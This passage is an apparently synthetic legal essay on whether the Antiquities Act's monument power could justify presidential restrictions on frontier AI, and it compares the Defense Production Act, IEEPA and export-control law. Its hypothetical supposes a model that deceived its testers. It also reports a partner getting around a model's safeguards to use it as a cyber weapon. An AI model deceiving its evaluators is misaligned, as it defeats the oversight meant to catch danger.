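# The Antiquities Act of 1906 as a Model for Executive Restrictions on Frontier AI

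## The Antiquities Act and the argument drawn from it

The Antiquities Act of 1906 allows the President of the United States to make federal land, or an object on it, a national monument by signing a public document called a proclamation, without a vote in Congress on that monument. Presidents have proclaimed 169 monuments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Monuments and the Antiquities Act* (2026), and 18 of the 21 Presidents since 1906 have created, enlarged, reduced or otherwise altered at least one. The Stonewall monument in New York covers less than an acre, while a single proclamation in 2016 enlarged the Papahānaumokuākea marine monument, around the Northwestern Hawaiian Islands, by about 283 million acres.

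The Antiquities Act lets a President protect large areas of federal land quickly by declaring them national monuments. Congress moves slowly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Someone who wants a President to restrict frontier AI under existing law might therefore cite the monuments as proof that American law allows such a step. Whether they prove it depends first on what the Act contains and where its legal force comes from.

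### Looting, and six years of failed bills

In the late nineteenth century, collectors were stripping the ancient Pueblo ruins of the Southwest for museums and private buyers. At Cliff Palace, a cliff dwelling at Mesa Verde in Colorado, they blew down walls with blasting powder, often only to let light into the darker rooms. They also burned so many beams as firewood that not one roof survived, according to a National Park Service history of the vandalism. At Chaco Canyon in New Mexico, an 1896 expedition hired the rancher and relic hunter Richard Wetherill as foreman to dig out Pueblo Bonito, a stone building of more than 600 rooms, according to the National Park Service's *Chaco Canyon and the Antiquities Act*. In *America's National Monuments*, a history published online by the National Park Service, Hal Rothman writes that alarm about Wetherill may have done more than anything else to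 win support for a law.

At the time, protecting a site as a national park required a separate act of Congress, which usually took several years, and the losses continued in the meantime. In 1900 Binger Hermann, head of the General Land Office (the bureau that managed public land), asked for a general law that would let the President protect sites by proclamation. His precedent was an 1891 law that let Presidents create forest reserves the same way.

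That precedent worried western members of Congress. By 1901 the executive had used the 1891 law to create 41 reserves covering more than 46 million acres, according to the National Park Service's *The Antiquities Act, 1900-06*. John Lacey of Iowa, who chaired the House Public Lands Committee, reported that its members seemed unanimously opposed to a general power to create parks. They would accept reservations of up to 320 acres each around ruins. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado was willing to accept 640 acres, according to NPS History. Several bills with acreage caps failed between 1900 and 1905, partly because archaeologists and the Smithsonian Institution were fighting over who would control excavations.

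The archaeologist Edgar Lee Hewett broke the deadlock with a draft presented in December 1905. He settled the quarrel among the agencies by leaving each department in charge of the ruins on its own land, but two other changes later mattered much more. The draft replaced the fixed acreage limits of earlier bills with a flexible limit on size. It also covered "other objects of historic or scientific interest", a phrase that Interior Department officials probably persuaded Hewett to add. On the House floor, John Hall Stephens of Texas asked Lacey whether the bill could tie up land as the forest law had done. "The object is entirely different," Lacey answered, saying that the bill was meant to preserve old objects and Indian remains. Theodore Roosevelt signed it on June 8, 1906.

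Critics of large monuments still cite Lacey's answer and the original concern with ruins. Defenders reply that Congress had proposals to cap acreage but enacted a text without a cap. The defenders have the stronger argument about the wording, since members voted on the text and not on Lacey's interpretation of it. But according to Rothman, the wording got through because most archaeological sites were tiny and few members saw a threat to their interests. A broad grant of power over AI would face more scrutiny in Congress today, which is one reason to look for that power in existing statutes.

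### The text, phrase by phrase

The Act is now codified at sections 320301 to 320303 of Title 54 of the U.S. Code. Its core is two short provisions, one on declaring monuments and one on reserving land. In the 1995 text of *16 USC 431*, these provisions were still a single sentence.

The first provision leaves the decision to the President personally, who "may, in the President's discretion", act. "May" creates no duty to protect anything, and no agency, state governor or committee of Congress has to agree. The President must announce the decision "by public proclamation".

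The President may declare "historic landmarks, historic and prehistoric structures, and other objects of ..." to be national monuments. The first two categories fit the ruins that Hewett and Lacey had toured together in 1902. The third is a catch-all, which Roosevelt used for the Grand Canyon as early as 1908. An object need not be under immediate threat to qualify, though Presidents often mention a threat.

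The object must also be "situated on land owned or controlled by the Federal Government". Private land can be included only if the owner relinquishes it and the Secretary of the Interior accepts it, under a further subsection (official text at GovInfo). A proclamation can follow quickly, as it did when the Secretary accepted a donated redwood forest in California on December 31, 1907, and Roosevelt proclaimed it the Muir Woods National Monument nine days later. No proclamation has turned private property into federal property against the owner's will, and nobody has tested in court whether one could.

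The second provision limits the land the President may reserve around the objects to "the smallest area compatible" with the care and management of what the monument protects. This smallest-area requirement sets no fixed acreage, so the amount of land allowed depends on the object. A President can justify reserving far more land for a canyon or an ecosystem than for a single cliff dwelling.

Congress later amended the Act to bar creating or enlarging national monuments in Wyoming without express congressional authorization. The Act contains no provision on whether a President may reduce or revoke a monument that an earlier President declared.

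### What a proclamation does, and what it leaves to other laws

A President can proclaim a monument without compiling evidence, holding a hearing or inviting comment. The Act prescribes no procedure, as the Congressional Research Service explains in a legal report of July 2026, and the statutes that normally impose procedures on the government do not apply. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which sets procedures for federal agencies and lets people sue over agency action, does not cover the President, because the President is not an "agency". For the same reason, a President need not prepare the environmental studies that the National Environmental Policy Act requires of agencies, or follow the steps that the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 sets for withdrawing land from use. Presidents usually choose to consult officials and local people anyway.

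Any restrictions on mining, logging, grazing or off-road driving in a national monument come from the proclamation, other statutes or the agency's management plan, rather than from monument status alone. Most proclamations since 1996 have closed the land to new mining claims and new mineral, oil and gas leases, and President Clinton's 2000 proclamation for the Giant Sequoia monument ended future timber production there. Some statutes restrict activities in national monuments. The Mineral Leasing Act, for example, prohibits new mineral leases inside them. The agency that runs the land also writes a management plan, which settles matters such as which roads stay open to vehicles.

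Existing uses may generally continue unless the proclamation precludes them or they conflict with the monument's purpose. Proclamations of the past fifty years have also typically protected "valid existing rights", such as a company's existing lease. Even at its strongest, a proclamation therefore tends to restrict new activities more than those people already have a legal right to carry out.

A designation is an official finding that something belongs to a legal category. It restricts people only if a rule attaches to that category and someone can enforce it. On federal land, both conditions were largely met before any President designated a monument, because the government owned the land and public-land law already existed. A President who declared a particular AI model dangerous would be making the same kind of finding, but another statute would have to determine how it affected the company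 that owns the model.

### Borrowed power

The President's power to create national monuments comes from Congress. The Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress authority over federal land, and Congress delegated part of that authority to the President in the Antiquities Act of 1906. Both critics and admirers often describe the Act as a way for Presidents to act without Congress. *A Monumental Tug-of-War*, a *National Review* article republished by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for property rights, describes the President as closing land "by unilateral dictate." That is accurate for individual monuments, on which no legislator votes, but not for the power to create them. In *Garfield County v. Trump* (2026), a case about Bears Ears and another Utah monument, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated that a President acts for the sovereign when staying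 within the statutory limits but not when exceeding them.

Congress may delegate in this way as long as it supplies an intelligible principle, meaning a standard to guide the official who uses the power. The law review article *Presidents Lack the Authority to Abolish or Diminish National Monuments* treats the Act as a plain example. The article then uses the same reasoning to argue that Presidents cannot undo monuments, because Congress delegated only the power to declare them.

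The standard way to sort claims of presidential power comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Jackson divided presidential action into three categories, according to what Congress has done on the subject.

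In the first category, the President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its maximum because it combines the President's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges the action carries a heavy burden. A monument proclamation that stays within the terms of the Antiquities Act falls into this category.

In the second, Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the President can rely only on independent constitutional powers, though the silence of Congress may in practice invite action. Withdrawals of public land are an example from before the Act. According to another National Park Service history, by July 1900 the General Land Office had withdrawn a large area around the ruins of Frijoles Canyon in New Mexico from sale and settlement while officials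 considered a park. No statute expressly gave the executive a general power to make such withdrawals. The Supreme Court nonetheless upheld a later withdrawal of oil land in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), reasoning that Congress had long known of the practice and let it stand.

In the third, the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and presidential power is at its lowest. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category. The government conceded that no statute authorized it, and Truman had not followed any of the laws Congress had passed on when and how the government could take over private plants. Justice Tom Clark pointed out in another concurring opinion that in 1947 Congress had considered letting Presidents seize plants in labor disputes and rejected the idea.

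Jackson called the grouping "somewhat over-simplified", but courts still use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* cites later Supreme Court decisions in which the Court considered whether Congress had authorized, prohibited or stayed silent about the President's action.

The steel case also shows the risk of justifying an AI restriction by urgency alone. Truman faced a war and a looming strike. Justice William Douglas accepted that the emergency was real but answered that it "did not create power". Clark, by contrast, thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, a President's independent power depends on how grave the situation is. A defender of emergency action on AI could draw on Clark's view, but the argument would fall in the second category and concern a private industry, with no statute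 behind it. The monuments would not support that argument, because every one of them rests on a statute. To rely on them as precedent, a President would need an act of Congress that does for AI models what the 1906 Act does for federal land.

### The argument for frontier AI

The government could restrict frontier AI in several ways, which require very different degrees of legal authority. It might halt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, or forbid runs above a certain size. It might allow the training but delay the model's release to customers until a set date or until a condition is met. Or it might only require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, or to report on its training and safeguards. A reporting duty takes some staff time and makes the company disclose some information it would otherwise keep secret. A halt stops a lawful business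 from using its own equipment, which is much closer to President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A statute that supports a reporting duty may therefore fall well short of supporting a halt.

No author appears to have applied the Antiquities Act to AI in print. The closest work is the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Call for Papers* on the Act and judicial review. It groups national monuments with "national security" tariffs on NATO allies and dubious declarations of emergency, and treats the monuments as the leading example of Presidents stretching their statutory powers while courts decline to consider whether the result is reasonable. *Call for Papers* thus criticizes the model that a supporter of AI restrictions would want it to recommend. A lecture published by the Institute for Law & AI predicts that crises caused by AI will enlarge the President's emergency powers, but its theme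 is the growth of the presidency.

This section therefore reconstructs the argument in its strongest form. Its conclusion is that a President, or an agency acting on the President's behalf, can impose a meaningful restriction on frontier AI now, without a new act of Congress, much as Presidents have protected land since 1906. The argument requires six premises.

1. **A statute now in force lets the executive restrict frontier AI on its own finding.** The monuments have the 1906 Act, under which the President's judgment is enough to start the process. An executive order cannot fill the gap by itself. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which uses the category "covered frontier model", can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution supplies the power.

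2. **The power reaches private developers as it reaches federal land.** A proclamation governs what people do on land that the government owns or controls. The AI restriction has to govern what companies do with their own computers and their own models.

3. **General words in an older law can cover the new subject.** If "objects of historic or scientific interest" could take in the Grand Canyon, the argument runs, then broad terms such as "national defense" can take in an AI model. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University has already objected to one such reading, calling parts of President Biden's executive order on AI an overreach that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, beyond its intended scope.

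4. **Courts will defer.** No court has struck down a monument because its objects lacked historic or scientific interest or because the reservation was too large. The argument needs judges to show similar restraint when the challenger is an AI company.

5. **The restriction will last long enough to matter.** How long that is depends on the measure. A report, once filed, has done its work, whereas a ban on large training runs fails if the next President lifts it, and successive Presidents have already redrawn Bears Ears several times.

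6. **Congress will tolerate the restriction or confirm it.** Congress has turned a number of monuments into national parks, Grand Teton and Acadia among them. It has also abolished some monuments outright, and it can repeal or narrow any power that it has delegated.

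## Existing laws a President could use against frontier AI

Current federal AI policy relies on companies' consent, so it does not satisfy the first premise, which calls for a statutory power to restrict them. Older laws on defense production, foreign emergencies and exports do let the executive compel companies, but only when there is a defense need or a foreign connection, and a model being dangerous is not enough by itself.

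### Voluntary review and a voluntary accord

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that tests what a model can do in cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency, which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, then decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models. One official makes the designation without a vote in Congress, as with a national monument.

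The consequences are much weaker than those of a monument designation. A developer may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. Under the signed order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order names no particular statute as its basis. A company that declines to take part breaks no law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists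 refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in the scheme.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), argues that the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture". That view gained some support on June 26, when a developer other than Anthropic announced that it had previewed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners. The process can therefore delay a wider release if the company agrees.

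The disclaimer about licensing limits only what its own section of the order authorizes, and a later clause preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board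 to police AI safety. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations but sets no legal penalty for companies that break it.

Trump signed another executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). No order compelling private developers to test or delay their models appears to have followed by early December. A President who wanted to compel them would have to rely on older statutes.

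### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get what the military needed from private industry. Its compulsory powers apply even to a company with no foreign customers, foreign owners or shipments abroad, which makes it the most obvious law for restricting a company inside the United States.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give two kinds of orders. Under the first, the priorities power, the President may require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work when the President "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the company must generally accept such an order, schedule it before ordinary ones and charge no more than it would charge anyone else. If obeying makes the company break a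 contract with another customer, the Act protects it from liability.

The second power is to allocate materials, services and facilities, again as the President thinks necessary for national defense. Under the same regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using particular facilities. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to hold back exports of masks and gloves so that it could direct them to American users. Anyone who wants to stop a training run under the Defense Production Act would probably start with this power.

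The regulations, however, treat allocation as a remedy for shortage. Agencies may use it only when priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defense, or when those orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Before the President can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the statute also requires findings that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). These rules suit masks in a pandemic much better than an AI model that the government thinks should not exist yet.

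A recent use of the Defense Production Act also aimed to increase production. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas capacity and parts of the electricity grid were essential to national defense, and the Energy Department used those determinations to fund projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that one was a $42 million contribution to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The payments came under Title III, which authorizes incentives but not orders to stop an activity. The determinations show how readily a President can find that something matters to national defense. A President has similar freedom in choosing objects for a monument, but here the finding makes money available to producers.

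Title II of the original Defense Production Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A President therefore cannot use today's Act to take over a data center the way President Truman tried to take over the steel mills.

Unlike the Antiquities Act, the powers that remain have an expiry date. They were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding act moved the date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the act 90–6, the House cleared it 370–48, and it became law on September 2 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). In the first days of December the powers are therefore still in force, with about a week left unless Congress extends them again. Congress usually does, but the compulsory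 powers lapsed in October and November 2025.

A pending House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but narrow Title I, so that the President could use the priorities power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A separate proposal that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a single extension of up to 180 days. Neither change would necessarily prevent a short restriction on AI.

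### The reporting duty of 2023

The Defense Production Act has already been the basis for one compulsory rule on frontier AI. The rule relied on the Act's power to collect information, which lets the President demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support national defense.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a large model with potentially dangerous uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can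 run a copy.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that rate would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

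This reporting duty did not stop a company from training or releasing a model, even after the company reported alarming test results. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

The Defense Production Act's purpose supports the Mercatus Center's charge of overreach. Congress wanted the military to get its supplies, whereas Biden's order monitored a technology for dangers to the public, whether or not the government meant to buy it. A defender of the order can reply that the Act's text lets the government collect information without buying anything, and that Commerce has used this power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. On this view, asking who is training large models and how well they guard the weights is another survey of an industry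 that matters to defense.

The defense is strongest for a survey of computing capacity and security. It is weaker for a continuing duty to report every round of red-team results, which comes closer to supervising a product than studying an industry. No court settled the question before the order was revoked. Even on the defenders' reading, the power covers only questions and inspections, so the government would need other authority to act on a danger revealed in a report.

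### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) authorizes most American economic sanctions. To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.

The President makes this finding personally, without a prior vote in Congress. The President need only publish the declaration, report to Congress and renew the emergency each year to keep it in force. Agencies such as the Treasury then write the detailed rules. This process is closer to a monument proclamation, in its speed and its reliance on one person's judgment, than anything in the Defense Production Act.

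Once the emergency exists, the President may investigate, regulate or prohibit a wide range of dealings in property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in that property. Sanctions regulations define an interest very broadly, to include indirect ones. A President could therefore forbid American companies to sell computing time to a hostile state's AI laboratory. The power does not extend to an American company's internal dealings.

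Executive Order 14110 used IEEPA within that limit. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The customer's foreign status provided the foreign connection that IEEPA requires. For domestic developers, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act.

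IEEPA also has an exemption that matters for software, which bars the President from using the law to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress wrote the exemption with publications, films and recordings in mind, and later added newer media such as CD-ROMs. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app whose users share such material.

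Whether model weights count as informational material is unsettled. A developer would argue that weights are purely information that a company can send over the internet as a file. The government would answer that weights function like a machine, and that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas. The government's argument seems to fit the exemption's purpose better, though the phrase "regardless of format" helps the developer. The exemption does not protect certain exports that the government already controls under export law, so the government's case would be stronger if the Commerce Department had restricted the weights first.

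Even where IEEPA applies, it gives the President only limited powers. The Supreme Court has held that the power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch restrict exports of goods, software and technology. It divides this authority between the President and the Secretary of Commerce. In practice, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes most decisions under the Export Administration Regulations. If the bureau controls an item, a company needs a license to export it, and the bureau can refuse to grant one.

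"Export" covers more than shipments abroad. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. This rule applies to employees as well as customers, but not to lawful permanent residents. The Act also covers "in-country transfer", which means a change of user or use within a foreign country and does not include domestic sales between American companies.

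The bureau can impose a control by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, or by telling one company by letter that a particular export now needs a license. It has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government does not publish the letters, which take effect at once, without public comment.

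The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, took the first route. Most of it concerned advanced AI chips, with different terms for close allies, arms-embargoed countries such as China, and the many countries in between. It also placed model weights on the control list for the first time. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Companies would have needed a license to send controlled weights abroad, with exceptions for some companies based in allied countries.

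The Diffusion Rule used the same computing threshold as Executive Order 14110. The order required companies that crossed the threshold to report to the government, while the rule would have required them to have a license or an exception to export the model's weights. Neither prohibited training above the threshold. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Thirteen months later, the same department took the second route and went further. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so within hours it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

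Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Dawn. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

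This episode is the best evidence for the first premise. An executive official made a finding, signed a letter and took two frontier models off the market the same day, without a vote in Congress and with about as little preparation as a monument proclamation needs. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none.

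The legal support for the letter depends on what it controlled. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including people the company might need to fix the problem.

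Commerce could instead aim at dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattack. If a model writes working instructions for such a tool, the answer may be controlled technology. That argument is plausible, but it covers only some of the model's answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards, making the model usable as a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

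The broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use a model remotely is an export, is the weakest. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the bureau lacks this power. A bill that has passed only one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means. The bureau's own advice is stronger evidence, since cloud companies have relied on it for years. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeds the government's statutory authority.

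On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He did not address Fable 5. By mid-July S&P Global was describing the controls as temporary. While they lasted, the controls stopped Americans from using the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A company that checked every customer's nationality could have kept selling in the United States. The letter also did not forbid Anthropic from training its next model.

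### How the statutes compare

| | Antiquities Act | Defense Production Act | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An object of historic or scientific interest on federal land | A national defense need, with added findings before controlling civilian distribution | A declared emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad | A national security or foreign policy reason to control an item |
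| **Who makes the finding** | The President | The President, or an agency head to whom the President delegates | The President | Usually the Commerce Department |
| **Whom it binds** | People using the reserved federal land | Businesses in the United States | People under US jurisdiction, in dealings with a foreign interest | Anyone exporting or re-exporting the item, including to foreign employees |
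| **What it can forbid** | New uses such as mining, through the proclamation and other land laws | Putting other work before a government order, or using allocated facilities for something else | Transactions in foreign-linked property, but not exports of informational materials | Sending an item abroad, or releasing technology to a foreign person, without a license |
| **Procedure** | A signed proclamation | An order to the company; new regulations usually need 30 days of public comment | A published declaration, reports to Congress and yearly renewal | A letter to one company, or a published rule |
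| **Expiry** | None | December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it | None for the Act itself | None |

Of these statutes, the Defense Production Act has the most direct reach over domestic industry but by far the lightest criminal penalties. A willful violation of a Title I order carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a frontier AI company, though the prison term might concern its executives, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Willful violations of IEEPA or the Export Control Reform Act carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

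### A 90-day halt to a training run

Suppose an American company is training a model in a private data center in the United States. The company has no foreign customer for the model and no plan to send it abroad. An early version has deceived its testers, and the President wants the company to stop training for 90 days while outside experts investigate.

Under the Defense Production Act, the President could immediately demand information from an AI developer, including its test results, training plan and security arrangements. Officials could also inspect its records, but the training run would continue during their review.

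To stop a training run, the government might place a priority order for the data center's computing power. If the Defense Department needed the whole cluster for 90 days, the company would have to do that work first and delay its own training. But the government would have to use the computers and pay for them, and the company could move the run to another data center. If officials had no real use for the computing power and only wanted to keep the computers occupied, the order would be a pretext, and the company could argue that it did nothing to promote national defense.

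An allocation directive looks more promising, since it can prohibit the use of a facility. The government would argue that the statute lets the President allocate facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense, which an uncontrolled model could threaten. The company would reply that allocating something means assigning it to one use over another, and a halt that leaves the chips idle doesn't assign them to any use. It would add that the regulations require a shortage, which the halt would not relieve. The company's argument is stronger. A President could still try an allocation directive, but this would be a new use of the power and a much larger step than the reporting duty that critics already called an overreach.

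IEEPA is even less useful. A President could meet its requirement of a foreign threat by declaring an emergency over foreign spies who want to steal the model, but the training run would still involve an American company using its own property. A foreign interest, such as a foreign bank's claim on the chips as security for a loan, could support restrictions on the loan or the chips, though a 90-day ban on training would be a strained way to address the bank's interest. The facts given include no such lender, so the statute does not reach the run.

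The Export Control Reform Act does not cover a domestic training run either, because nothing leaves the country. Commerce could require a license before the company shares controlled technology or source code with foreign employees. If they made up much of the team, the run might slow or even stop. The requirement would not affect a company whose engineers were all citizens or permanent residents.

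If the same company planned to copy the weights to a data center abroad when training ended, the difficulties over remote access would disappear, because sending an item out of the United States is plainly an export. Commerce could tell the company by letter that it needs a license for the transfer, then refuse one or leave the application undecided for 90 days. The company might dispute whether weights are "technology" under the Act, but the Diffusion Rule had already treated them that way. It would have a better argument if it planned to publish the weights for anyone to download, because the export regulations generally exclude published information and software.

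IEEPA might now apply as well. If a foreign company received the weights, it would have an interest in them, so the President could declare an emergency and prohibit the transaction. The dispute would then be over whether the weights fall under the exemption for informational materials. A President who could use the export statute would have little reason to risk losing that dispute.

The Defense Production Act gives the President little basis for blocking the transfer of model weights abroad. In 2020, the government used the Act to restrict mask exports because every mask that left the country meant one fewer for American hospitals. Copying weights to a foreign server leaves the original in place, so it creates no shortage for an allocation order to correct.

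With the changed fact, the President has a credible way to delay the transfer for 90 days but still no clear way to stop the training. The company could finish the model on schedule and sell access to American customers while its license application was pending.

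## Power over federal land and power over private companies

Anyone who cites the monuments as a model for AI policy has to explain how a power over federal land could reach companies that train models on their own computers, usually on private land. In two cases, courts let a monument affect property that the government did not own, but for reasons that don't apply to a private data center. One monument led to limits on a private ranch, and the government won that case because it held an older right to the water. Another covers seabed that the United States does not own, and the government won that case because nobody else had comparable authority there.

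### The government as owner and lawmaker

The monument power comes from the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make "all needful Rules and Regulations" for federal property. A dispute over wild burros shows how much the clause covers. In 1974 a New Mexico rancher complained that burros were bothering his cattle and eating their feed around a well on federal land. The state's Livestock Board rounded up 19 of them and sold them at auction, although a 1971 act of Congress protected wild burros on public land.

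In *Kleppe v. New Mexico* (1976), New Mexico argued that Congress could protect federal land from animals but could not protect the animals for their own sake. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. It held that Congress has "the powers both of a proprietor and of a legislature" over public land and that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Monuments are legally simple because the federal government both owns the land and makes the laws that govern it. Like any landowner, it can refuse to let people mine or log its land, but it can also make ignoring that refusal a crime. A mining company needs permission to use federal land, whereas an AI company that owns its chips can run them without permission, so the government needs a law to restrict that use.

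The Property Clause gives Congress some power over private land. In *Camfield v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court upheld an order to remove a landowner's fences, which stood on private land but enclosed about 20,000 acres of public land. In *Kleppe*, the Court confirmed that Congress may regulate conduct on private land to protect federal property, but it declined to decide how far Congress could protect burros that strayed onto private ranches. According to *Property Clause*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the broadest reading of the clause covers any private conduct that affects federal land.

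A supporter of AI restrictions could argue from *Camfield* that federal property includes the government's computers, and that a model able to break into them endangers that property more than the fences endangered public land. This might justify an act of Congress against AI systems that attack federal networks. It does not help a President acting alone, because the Property Clause gives the power to Congress. Congress had banned the fences in *Camfield* by an 1885 statute, but the Antiquities Act only lets the President declare monuments and reserve land for them.

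### The ranch and the pupfish

The most useful case for extending the monument power to private business began at Devil's Hole, a limestone cavern in the Nevada desert. Its pool, 65 feet long and 10 feet wide, is the only natural home of a small fish called the Devil's Hole pupfish. In 1952 President Truman added the cavern and 40 acres around it to Death Valley National Monument.

In 1968 the Cappaert family began pumping groundwater on their 12,000-acre ranch, at a site two and a half miles from the cavern. The ranch employed more than 80 people. Its wells drew on the same underground water as the pool. The pool had stood about 1.2 feet below a copper marker on the wall, but by 1972 it had dropped to 3.93 feet below, exposing much of the rock shelf where the pupfish spawned. A federal court permanently barred the Cappaerts from pumping so much that the water fell more than 3.0 feet below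 the marker.

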